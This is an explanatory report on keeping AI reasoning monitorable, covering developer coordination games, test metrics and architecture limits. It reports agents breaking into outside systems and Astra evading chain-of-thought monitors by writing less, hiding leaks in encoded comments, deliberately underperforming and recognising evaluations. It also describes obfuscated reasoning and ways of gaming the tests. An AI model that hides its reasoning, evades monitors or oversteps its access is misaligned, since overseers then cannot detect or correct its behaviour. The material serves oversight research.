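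Most defenders of CoT monitoring don't claim it will last. A summary of the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues describes the monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not work for a superintelligence even if it reasoned in English. The measure would give researchers more time to study capable models and practise safety techniques while the job is easier. On this view, the important question is what replaces CoT monitoring and when. The OpenAI employee roon predicted in September that within a year, monitors reading a model's internal activity would be at least as good as CoT monitoring. Greenblatt doubted this and pointed out that the prediction could come true simply because CoT monitoring had become nearly worthless.

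A readable trace also lets people without technical training judge for themselves, which a detector of internal activity does not.

Delaney has raised a different doubt, about his own proposal. If developers keep their models' reasoning readable for a few years and the agreement then collapses, they might rush to apply huge amounts of computing power to the architectures they had ruled out. Capabilities could jump suddenly just as monitoring stopped working. He is undecided, but guesses that CoT is still worth trying to preserve. How bad the jump would be depends largely on how the agreement ends. Developers could relax a limit in small steps as other monitoring methods improved, which would leave less capability to gain all at once.

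### The monitorability tax

Writers use the term "monitorability tax" for several different costs.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising bad thoughts in a model's chain of thought during training can improve its behaviour at first. With enough pressure, though, the model learns to hide the thoughts and misbehave anyway. A developer that leaves the chain of thought alone gives up the early improvement.

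OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation needed to run a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can sometimes match the larger one, and its longer reasoning is easier to monitor. This option isn't available at the frontier, where no smaller model can match the best one, however long it reasons.

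A developer's biggest sacrifice in preserving monitorability may be the efficiency it forgoes by avoiding latent reasoning. Nobody has measured this loss, because no developer has confirmed using such an architecture in a frontier model. Delaney and his co-authors asked an informal sample of people working on technical AI safety how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence. The median answer was ten times, with huge variation. Delaney guessed that developers would probably abandon readable reasoning if keeping it meant forgoing more than about a threefold efficiency gain. Both figures are guesses, and the first comes from people who work on the risks of latent reasoning, but they suggest that the efficiency loss could become too large for developers to accept out of goodwill.

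The only measured figure is for the computation used to run monitors, including the detectors of internal activity, and it does not include the burden of keeping the reasoning readable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, inference being the computation a model does when it runs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster. That is too high, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 of monitored work is a sixth of the combined total, and a cluster also does other work. eWeek also relays OpenAI's statement that it will not pass the cost directly to customers.

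The tax may currently be close to zero. If latent reasoning were already much better, some developer would probably have released a model that used it. But if OpenAI is right that Astra's decline came from greater capability, the tax takes another form, because keeping a model as monitorable as its predecessor might mean not making it much smarter. For a company whose business is selling smarter models, that could be a much bigger sacrifice than giving up 20 percent of its inference compute.

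### Who pays and who benefits

A developer also benefits from keeping its models' reasoning readable. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought could be far better at catching reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. A weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor the stronger o3-mini. Reward hacking makes products worse, so developers have a commercial reason to catch it. OpenAI's review of its training runs is an expensive example of the same kind of debugging. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general, which would give even a selfish developer a reason to invest in monitoring.

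These private benefits weaken the argument for a shared bound but probably don't defeat it. A company debugging its product needs to catch common failures, but protecting everyone else from a rare disaster takes much higher recall, and the company gets only part of the benefit of achieving it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, used an account belonging to a customer of another service, and took over an application that someone else was hosting on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI also suffered what it calls "great cost and delays to frontier research", but much of the harm fell on companies that had no say in how it monitored its agents.

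OpenAI's own history supports this. The company had invented much of the technique, believed in it and had good private reasons to use it, but still hadn't extended it to the workloads where the trouble started. That may have been an oversight rather than a response to competition, but in either case private benefit did not lead to enough monitoring.

### What developers expect of one another

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that most frontier developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to preserve it without assurance that its competitors will too. Existing guidance offers little assurance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, advises in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" A developer under competitive pressure can argue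 that all else isn't equal, so the advice doesn't apply.

Some company policies explicitly depend on what rivals do. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each developer may find such a clause prudent, but if several have one, a single release of this kind could lead all of them to relax their requirements.

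Developers sometimes slow their own work without waiting for others to do the same. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. But the pause was short, and it followed an embarrassing incident that the company itself had caused.

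*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyzed such races before reasoning models existed. In its model, teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Teams also have a level of enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

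When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. In this model, the danger increases with more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information about capabilities. This suggests that telling rivals how far ahead an AI model is could lead them to cut safety, even though telling them how it reasons could reassure them.

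Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They treat responsible development as a collective action problem that companies can sometimes solve. They say companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another to do so, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by exploiting others who cooperate. A small numerical example shows how much cooperation depends on the gain from exploiting others.

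### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two developers each decide whether to keep readable reasoning or drop it. Dropping it takes an amount *g* from the rival, for instance by winning its customers. It also makes the world more dangerous for both, which lowers each developer's payoff by 4 when the first one drops it and by 1 more when the second does. If both drop it, their gains from each other cancel out and each ends up at −5.

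| *g* | Both keep | You drop, rival keeps | You keep, rival drops | Both drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −7 | −5 |
| 5 | 0 | +1 | −9 | −5 |

Whatever the rival does, a developer does better by keeping when *g* is 0.5 and by dropping when *g* is 5. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers drop and end up at −5, although both would have preferred 0.

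When *g* is 3, the developers are in an assurance game, in which each wants to do what the other does. If the rival keeps monitorability, a developer that drops it gets −1 instead of 0. If the rival drops it, a developer that keeps it gets −7 instead of −5. Both keeping it and both dropping it are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

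Let *p* be the probability a developer assigns to its rival dropping. Keeping then has an expected value of −7*p*, and dropping has an expected value of −1 × (1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or −1 − 4*p*. Keeping is better only when *p* is below one third. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets *p* at one half, should drop. For other values of *g* between 1 and 4, the threshold is (4 − *g*)/3, so as the competitive gain grows, a developer must trust its rival more for keeping to be the better choice.

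Private benefits from readable traces raise the value of *p* below which a developer should keep them. If the traces are worth 1 to a developer for debugging and *g* = 3, it should keep them as long as *p* is below two thirds. Better debugging tools that rely on readable reasoning would therefore make an agreement easier to sustain.

The example assumes that the first developer to drop monitorability does most of the damage, which is plausible if a single unmonitored frontier model could cause a disaster affecting everyone. If the second drop did as much damage as the first, each developer's expectations about the other wouldn't matter. Each would keep monitorability when *g* was below 4 and drop it when *g* was above 4. The example also leaves out everyone except the two developers. Customers might gain from cheaper models, and the public might suffer far more from an accident than the companies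 do, so the best outcome for developers may not be the best overall.

### How a rumour could start a race

In the assurance case, a false report that one developer will drop readable reasoning can lead both to drop it. Suppose *g* is 3 and a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will drop readable reasoning. Keeping it is worth −1.4 and dropping it is worth −1.8, so the developer keeps it. Then a false news story raises its estimate to 40 percent. Keeping it is now worth −2.8 and dropping it is worth −2.6, so the developer drops it, although the rival has changed nothing. The rival sees this and has a reason to drop it too.

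This is essentially what Pachocki feared when he complained that "confused reporting" about Astra could set off a race into unmonitorability. His complaint makes sense only if rivals would prefer to keep reasoning readable provided others do too. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would drop readable reasoning regardless of the reporting.

A private correction may not be enough to stop such a race, because a developer that knows the story is false might still worry that its rival believes it and is about to act on it. Everyone has to hear the correction and know that the others have heard it. Pachocki's public post served this purpose well, but it came from the company under suspicion, and outsiders could not check his statement about computational depth.

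The more developers there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that all the others will preserve monitorability. If a developer has three rivals and thinks each has an independent 15 percent chance of letting monitorability fall, it should expect about a 39 percent chance that at least one will. The two-player threshold doesn't carry over exactly, but the example shows why developers can still be nervous when most of them are trustworthy.

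### Which remedy fits which case

When dropping readable reasoning brings only a small competitive gain, developers don't need an agreement to keep it. They may still need evidence that the gain is small, since a company that overestimates it could drop readable reasoning by mistake.

In the assurance case, credible disclosure can be enough, because each developer will keep its reasoning readable if it believes the others are doing the same. The architecture proposal from Redwood Research would supply evidence that they are. Disclosure can backfire, though, if the news is bad. OpenAI was open about Astra's decline, and a rival reading the results could reasonably have become more pessimistic about the industry's direction. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* takes Astra as a sign that reputation alone may not be enough, because OpenAI released the model despite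 considerable criticism of the results.

In a prisoner's dilemma, disclosure shows developers when a rival defects but doesn't remove the incentive to defect. They need binding limits that penalize dropping monitorability. When *g* is 5, a penalty slightly above 1 makes keeping monitorability worthwhile if the rival also keeps it. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which developers still need to trust each other. A penalty above 4 makes keeping it the better choice whatever the rival does.

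Repeated releases can sometimes replace a penalty, because a developer that drops monitorability today can expect its rivals to do the same next time. With *g* at 5, a developer that drops gains 1 now and loses 5 in every later round, so it does better not to drop if it values each round at more than a sixth of the one before. But rivals have to notice the drop quickly, and later rounds have to matter. Rodriguez describes how the second condition could fail. If AI systems take over AI research, a company that pauses for a month could fall several months behind, and the gap could keep growing. An early lead might then be decisive, which would raise *g* and weaken the threat of retaliation at the same time.

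Delaney and colleagues likewise match the remedy to the size of the tax. Voluntary commitments between companies could work if the tax is fairly low. If it is higher, a government could require monitorable reasoning from all advanced models sold in its jurisdiction, or refuse to buy models without it. International agreement becomes necessary if developers would otherwise move their research abroad or lose to foreign rivals. They also want outside researchers to work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case monitorable reasoning can't be preserved.

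The game developers face may depend on why monitorability is falling. On heavy use of latent reasoning, the public evidence looks most like an assurance game. OpenAI employees have called for a joint commitment, and the company reportedly limited looping in Astra to keep the reasoning legible, which it would have had little reason to do if the immediate gain outweighed everything else. However, public calls for commitment are weak evidence of what a developer will do, and the informal estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain suggests that the game could change. Where monitorability falls because models are getting smarter, restraint means giving up capability itself, so the gain from defecting is much larger and disclosure alone is unlikely to hold developers back.

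## A minimum score for monitorability

An outcome bound could be a minimum monitorability score that every developer's models have to reach. The score would have to mean the same thing at every company, and no existing score does. Researchers have several measures that could serve, but they designed them mainly to track how models change over time, which is easier than deciding whether a rival has broken a promise.

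### How a test produces a score

A monitorability test needs a model doing a task, a monitor answering a question about what the model did, and a label recording what happened. The label is the hardest of these to get, because in ordinary use nobody knows which runs contain misbehaviour. Testers therefore have to construct situations where they can find out.

The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* measures monitorability in three ways. In outcome-property tests, a grader can check the model's output directly, for example to see whether code cheats the scoring, and the monitor has to predict the result. In process tests, the task has only a few workable solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In intervention tests, the testers make a change, such as adding a hint to the prompt, and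 the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.

Nobody can observe the hint's influence directly, so intervention tests estimate it by running the same problem many times with the hint and many times without it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 80 percent with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, so it influenced at least 75 percent of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint. This minimum share is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the rates with and without the hint. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 60 percent of those answers, its score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

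Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that epidemiologists use the same quantity and call it the excess fraction. It gives the minimum share of answers the hint influenced but doesn't identify which ones, so the score describes a model's chains of thought as a group and cannot settle a dispute about a single run.

### Recall, false alarms and what the monitor sees

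Recall is the share of misbehaviour cases that a monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1, so a minimum for recall alone would be easy to meet and would not show that a monitor is useful.

*Monitoring Monitorability* uses a metric called g-mean², which is recall multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate. A monitor with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 scores 0.81. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0.

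A single score is convenient, but monitors that differ in ways developers care about can receive the same score. A recall of 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 0.20 gives a g-mean² of 0.76, and so does a recall of 0.80 with a false-positive rate of 0.05. In a million runs with 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, the more sensitive monitor would miss 50 cases and raise about 200,000 false alarms, while the other would miss 200 and raise about 50,000. Which is better depends on the consequences of an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again. An agreement would probably do better to fix a false-positive rate and require a minimum recall at that rate.

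A minimum score would also have to specify what the monitor sees. OpenAI uses three scopes: a CoT-only monitor sees the inputs and the CoT; an action-only monitor sees the inputs, the outputs, and the tool calls and their results; and a full-context monitor sees all of these. Uplift is the gain from adding the CoT to what an action-only monitor sees. If an action-only monitor has a recall of 0.70 and a full-context monitor 0.92, the uplift is 22 percentage points.

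Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of scope. In one OpenAI test, researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system. The CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack until they added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was in use. Astra then wrote much less, and sometimes nothing, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. The full-context monitor still caught them all because the actions were so incriminating. This model might fail a minimum for CoT-only recall but easily pass one for full-context recall.

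Full-context recall is the better candidate for a minimum score, because it is closest to how developers monitor in practice and they ultimately want to catch misbehaviour. But if most of the tests are blatant attacks, recall can stay high while the reasoning becomes nearly useless. The tests therefore need to include enough quiet misbehaviour, such as deliberate underperformance, where actions reveal little.

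Uplift would reveal the loss, but it is a poor choice for a minimum score. It shrinks when the reasoning becomes less informative, but also when developers get better at monitoring actions, so a developer could raise its uplift by neglecting its action monitor. Action-only scores can also be hard to interpret. In a test where Astra and its predecessor Sol both leaked the same confidential figures, Astra hid them in conspicuously encoded comments on a web page, while Sol used acrostics, captions and image metadata. The monitor did better on Astra, which OpenAI attributes to Astra being worse at hiding the leak.

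### What OpenAI's suite found, and how noise can mislead

The original suite had 13 evaluations, according to *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods. The results showed that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length, and that reading the CoT worked better than watching actions alone in nearly every setting. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability, which the survey presents as encouraging. Astra has since given developers less reason to be reassured, but the link between longer reasoning and better monitoring still holds.

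The suite is also used outside OpenAI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses its method to compare a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash. Beam's developers chose GLM-5.3-Flash partly because it exposes its full chain of thought. The two models did equally well on the process tasks and on one of the intervention tests. Of the existing tests, this suite is probably the most likely to become a common standard.

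Its history also shows how a minimum score could lead to a false accusation. Intervention tests can only use problems where the intervention changes the model's behaviour, because otherwise there is no influence to detect. At first, OpenAI kept every problem where the measured effect was above zero. But it measured each effect over a limited number of runs, so when an intervention did nothing, about half of the measurements would still be above zero by chance. The monitor then lost marks for failing to detect influence that didn't exist.

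During one frontier training run, this made monitorability seem to fall in a test of deliberate underperformance. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. Their corrected method uses 60 percent of the runs on each problem to decide whether the problem counts, which requires an effect of more than 1.96 standard errors. It then calculates the score from the other 40 percent. A chance fluctuation can still make a problem qualify, but it no longer inflates the effect used in the score. With the correction, from about step 600 of the training run, too few problems qualified for OpenAI to report a score. If a minimum score had been binding, the original method might have put the company in breach because of noise.

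Other researchers have adapted the approach in ways that make their numbers hard to compare. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) keeps cases where the intervention changes the output at least 5 percent of the time, and Bürger and colleagues require an effect above 8 percentage points. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) keeps every question with a positive effect and uses a score from a different benchmark, MonitorBench, that does not penalize false alarms.

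Bürger and colleagues also leave out false alarms, because they argue that intervention experiments usually can't supply reliable negative cases. To count false alarms, testers need cases where the hint certainly had no influence. But a hint that fails to push a model towards the expected answer may still have pushed it towards another one. If Bürger and colleagues are right, one of the two factors in g-mean² is unreliable for this type of test.

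A model that almost never misbehaves may have no monitorability score. OpenAI reports no score for an outcome-property test with fewer than three cases of the behaviour in question, or for an intervention test where fewer than 10 percent of the problems show a detectable effect. Developers would need to agree on whether a missing score counts as a pass. It shouldn't count automatically, because the little misbehaviour that remains could be very hard to detect.

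### Cheaper measures

In October 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Scott Emmons and Roland Zimmermann proposed a much less resource-intensive method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4, separately for legibility and coverage. A chain of thought gets 3 for legibility if it is mostly understandable with occasional difficult phrases, and 3 for coverage if it contains most but not all of the necessary steps.

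The team grades only correct answers to hard problems. On easy problems, a model can settle on an answer without the chain of thought and then write a justification. Wrong answers often come from confused reasoning, so including them would make the scores partly reflect the model's ability. To check the grader, the team deliberately damaged good traces, for instance by encoding them or deleting important steps, and the scores fell as expected.

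Five models available in 2025 scored above 97 percent for legibility and above 95 percent for coverage. All five would have passed a 95 percent floor, and the team that tested them considered the differences between them mostly negligible. Its method is useful for detecting when reasoning turns to gibberish or disappears, but it doesn't test whether a monitor catches misbehaviour, and the team presents it as a complement to adversarial testing.

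The grader also has a loophole. It gives full marks for coverage to a trace that presents a multiple-choice answer as a guess, since a guess has no reasoning to leave out. A model could reason outside the trace and label its answer a guess. The team suggests checking that answers are rarely labelled as guesses.

CoT controllability is also an unreliable stand-in for monitorability, though a program can measure it by checking, for example, whether a model avoided a word or wrote in capitals. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with results on six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the evaluation. Two developers' models could meet the same limit on controllability and still differ in how much a monitor catches.

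Restricting the tests to hard problems doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought will be useful for monitoring. Bürger and colleagues gave four openly available models a difficult medical diagnosis task. They counted the chain of thought as necessary when a model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the answer without it. Among correct answers with a necessary chain of thought, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent. The chain of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

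They think this is because a model may need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. For instance, it might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in its chain of thought, then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. They expect monitoring to become reliable when what is being monitored takes many consecutive passes by itself, but this is still a hypothesis. The experiments used benign tasks and fairly small models, but they suggest that a high score on elaborate sabotage, which takes planning, would be weak evidence that monitoring could catch a subtle bias in a model's advice.

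### Five indicators and an audit

In the November 2026 edition of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman argue that no single measure is enough. They say monitoring depends on five conditions: the CoT must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the model's actual computation, a monitor must be able to catch harm with it, and reading it must add something beyond watching the model's actions. They propose one indicator for each condition.

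| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Authors' rating out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access | Raw reasoning and architecture details, to qualified outsiders | 22 for reasoning, 17 for architecture |
| Naturalness | Average legibility on a 0–4 scale | 18 |
| Faithfulness | Results from a suite of three kinds of test | 19 to 20 |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitoring system | 19 |
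| Uplift | Monitor performance with CoT only, actions only and both | 16 |

The faithfulness suite tests for three failures. The first kind of test adds a cue that changes the model's answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue. The second alters the reasoning and checks whether performance drops, as it should if the model was using what it wrote. The third rewords the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If performance drops in this test, the exact wording may have been carrying hidden information.

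The five indicators come from a list of 21 candidates. Each candidate's rating is the sum of scores from 1 to 5 for how informative the measure is, whether a validated method exists, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily a developer could produce it, and how likely companies would be to adopt it. The best candidate for each condition was chosen, rather than the five with the highest ratings overall. Uplift was therefore included with a rating of 16, while real-world cases of models evading monitors, rated 18, were left out in favor of detection. Architecture details were added despite their lower rating because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while doing more of its reasoning elsewhere.

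Some informative candidates scored poorly because companies would not want to disclose them or outsiders could not check them. The authors consider training pressure on the chain of thought the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning, but it scored only 12. The ratings are rough because the rubric defines only 1 and 5, and the authors assigned the ratings themselves, then asked about ten researchers whether the top results looked reasonable.

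Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. No developer reports all five indicators, but at least one has reported each of them. Davies and Bearman take this as evidence that reporting the full set is feasible. That is a generous reading, because they rate all three companies' disclosures as full for uplift but only partial for the other four indicators. A partial rating can mean that a company tested a single domain, published the result in a research paper rather than a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

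Even the full disclosures on uplift use different tasks, conditions and metrics. On detection, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both report results from LinuxArena, which tests AI agents in realistic software environments. That is a start, but two companies' results from the same environment may not be comparable if they use different monitors and instructions to the model.

### A floor of 0.85

In this illustrative example, Models A and B are equally easy to monitor at any given length of reasoning. A monitor has a recall of 0.95 on either model's long traces and 0.70 on its short ones. Model A writes long traces in 80 percent of runs and Model B in 30 percent. If misbehaviour is equally common in long and short runs, average recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90 for Model A, and 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775 for Model B.

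Model A passes a floor of 0.85 on the average score, and Model B fails it. If the floor is instead applied to traces of the same length, both models pass on long traces and both fail on short ones. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol showed a similar pattern in several tests, where much of the gap came from how little Astra wrote.

The average is the better basis for a floor because it reflects the traces a model writes, but it is easier to manipulate. Model B would reach 0.85 if it wrote long traces in 60 percent of runs, and its developer might achieve this by testing at a higher reasoning setting than most customers use. To prevent this, the test would have to match the mix of trace lengths in real use.

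Even that could be misleading if misbehaviour is more common in short traces. If half of Model A's misbehaviour occurred in short traces, its recall would be 0.825, below the floor, even though 80 percent of its traces were long.

Sampling error is another difficulty. With 200 independent test cases, the standard error of a recall of 0.85 is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 0.025, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends about five points either way. A model whose true recall was 0.82 would pass about 15 percent of the time by luck. A developer that failed could retest with new cases until it passed, unless the agreement forbade it.

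The agreement could instead require the whole range to lie above the floor, in which case a model tested on 200 cases would need to score about 0.90. Or it could require more cases. Reducing the uncertainty to one point either way would take about 4,900 cases of misbehaviour, which would mean nearly 100,000 test runs if a model misbehaved in 5 percent of them. The number could be higher still, because several runs of the same problem provide less information than the same number of runs on different problems.

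### Tests that stop measuring what they should

If a common test were public, companies could compare their results more easily, but they could also train on it more easily. OpenAI's April release omitted evaluations that rely on private or restricted data and included only parts of some others, so a rival that runs the public version is running a somewhat different test. Publishing the rest would let other companies replicate OpenAI's results, but it would also let any of them tune a model to do well.

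Training a model to be monitorable isn't necessarily cheating. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes methods for training models after pretraining so that their reasoning reveals more of what influenced them. If a model became more open in general, the minimum score would have served its purpose. But the model might only learn to mention the kinds of hints that testers plant. Measuring false alarms helps detect a model that misleads the monitor by mentioning every hint, including those it ignored, but not one that reports planted hints accurately and omits all other influences. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* therefore adds a separate check on whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, to guard against scores that reflect only superficial sensitivity.

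Models may also recognise a test without any training on it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Monitorability scores have the same weakness, because a model could write more openly in what it takes to be a test than it does elsewhere.

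OpenAI asked models to make themselves more or less monitorable while they cheated on coding tasks. Astra could lower the monitor's recall on request but seemed unable to raise it. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a model can't make itself more monitorable just for a test. But a model could still meet a minimum score by reasoning normally during the test and concealing things afterwards.

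A minimum score could apply to ordinary conditions, where nobody encourages the model to hide anything, or to adversarial conditions, where testers do. Scores can differ greatly between the two. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. Telling Astra only that its reasoning was monitored made no such difference in that test.

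Ordinary tests measure what a monitor would catch when the model isn't trying to evade it, so a model that is good at concealment could pass. Adversarial tests measure that ability, but the score depends on how hard the testers push, and a developer testing its own model has a reason not to push very hard. A model might also fail an adversarial test even if it isn't inclined to hide anything unprompted. Korbak and colleagues warn that most of the risk may come from cases where someone is trying to evade monitoring, and a minimum score on ordinary tests alone would not cover those cases. An agreement would probably need a separate minimum for each kind of test.

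### Whether the floor should rise with capability

There is no accepted way to derive the right minimum score. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear what level of monitorability would be sufficient for safety in a given domain. The 0.85 in the example above is arbitrary. Micah Carroll's argument for shared bounds does imply that the minimum should rise as models become more capable. If the damage that misaligned behaviour can do grows with capability, a fixed recall becomes less safe with each generation of models.

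Suppose each undetected incident could do twice as much damage, and incidents are no less frequent. To keep the expected damage constant, a developer would have to halve the share it misses, which means raising recall from 0.85 to 0.925. If the potential damage doubled again, recall would have to reach 0.9625. Minimum scores this high are also hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a monitor misses fewer than one case in 100, testers would need about 300 cases without a miss.

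More capable models have been getting harder to monitor. If that continues, a rising minimum score will eventually limit capability. Some people would consider that the purpose of a minimum, but companies would be less likely to sign an agreement if they could foresee the limit.

A developer could delay that moment by finding other ways to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI says it wants to maintain monitorability, but not necessarily by reading the CoT. The alternatives it mentions are monitoring a model's internal activity and getting models to confess. Developers could use such methods to meet a floor on overall detection but not a floor on CoT-only recall, which might oblige them to preserve readable reasoning after something better had replaced it.

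### Why Davies and Bearman do not prescribe a test

Davies and Bearman specify what developers should disclose but let them choose the evaluations, an approach the researchers they consulted also advised. They want developers to be free to adopt better methods as these appear and to have less of a fixed target to game. Reporting several indicators together also makes gaming easier to notice, since a company that inflated its faithfulness scores while its monitor kept missing things would have visibly inconsistent results.

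Letting each company choose its own misbehaviour cases, monitor and reasoning settings is sensible for disclosure, because readers can take the differences between tests into account and an imperfect number is better than none. In a pact, however, it is a serious weakness. A company that promises to keep recall above 0.85 commits to very little if it can pass by choosing easier cases. Rivals would know this, so the promise would give them little reason to hold back.

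The paper proposes a fixed scale for naturalness and, for detection, standardised scenarios with a shared set of threat types so that readers can compare developers. A pact could go further by fixing the monitor's scope, the false-positive rate, the mix of trace lengths and the conditions, while regularly replacing the tasks. New tasks would differ in difficulty, so testers would have to run the old and new sets on the same models to find the score on the new set that matches the old minimum.

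Developers could also avoid needing a common number by each promising that a new model won't score far below its predecessor on the company's own tests. This would be easier to agree on, but a company with a low starting score would never have to raise it, and small losses would add up. If the limit were a drop of 0.03 per release, a developer could go from a recall of 0.95 to 0.83 in four releases without breaking the rule.

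## Limits on architecture and on training

A developer can't measure a model's monitorability until it has trained the model, and by then it has spent a lot of money and has a strong reason to release the model. Developers can agree on bounds on architecture and training while a model is still a plan, and each can tell in advance whether its plan complies. Most proposals concern two practices: building models that can reason at length without writing the reasoning down, and training that rewards a chain of thought for how it looks.

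### How to compute opaque serial depth

A limit on architecture needs a measure of how much hidden reasoning a design allows. The usual candidate is opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. Google DeepMind's *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* adapts this measure from the theory of logic circuits. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers have no firm definition of a layer.

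To compute the depth, researchers break the model's calculation into simple operations that each take at most two numbers. They mark the points where information is readable, such as the prompt and each written token. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from one readable point to the next. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because the first step can add four pairs at once, the second two pairs and the third the last pair. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

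The paper calculates the depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function, which take two steps. The second needs a multiplication, a sum of four numbers and an activation function, which take four steps. The output needs a multiplication and a sum of four numbers, which take three steps. The total depth is therefore 9.

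The same result can usually be calculated in several ways, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without a size limit, a huge lookup table could make a deep computation appear shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest version of a real model, so researchers calculate upper bounds. The DeepMind team calculated bounds by hand of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, and 11,662 for the 27B version. The team's automatic calculator gives figures about 28 percent higher, but it takes seconds instead of the hours a careful hand calculation can take.

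A model's design can greatly change its depth, as a simplified example that counts only layers shows. An ordinary model with 100 layers has a depth of 100. If it instead ran 60 of those layers four times and the other 40 once, its depth would be 40 + 4 × 60 = 280. If it instead ran each layer once per token but fed its internal state forward across 1,000 tokens, with nothing readable in between, its depth would be 1,000 × 100 = 100,000.

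In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research give a rough conversion from layers to full depth. They put the depth of a standard transformer at about *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the internal list of numbers for each token, and *S* is the number of tokens in the context. If *d* is 8,192 and *S* is about a million, each layer contributes 52 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps.

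| Design | Layers between readable points | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 100-layer model | 100 | 8,900 |
| 60 of the layers run four times | 280 | 25,000 |
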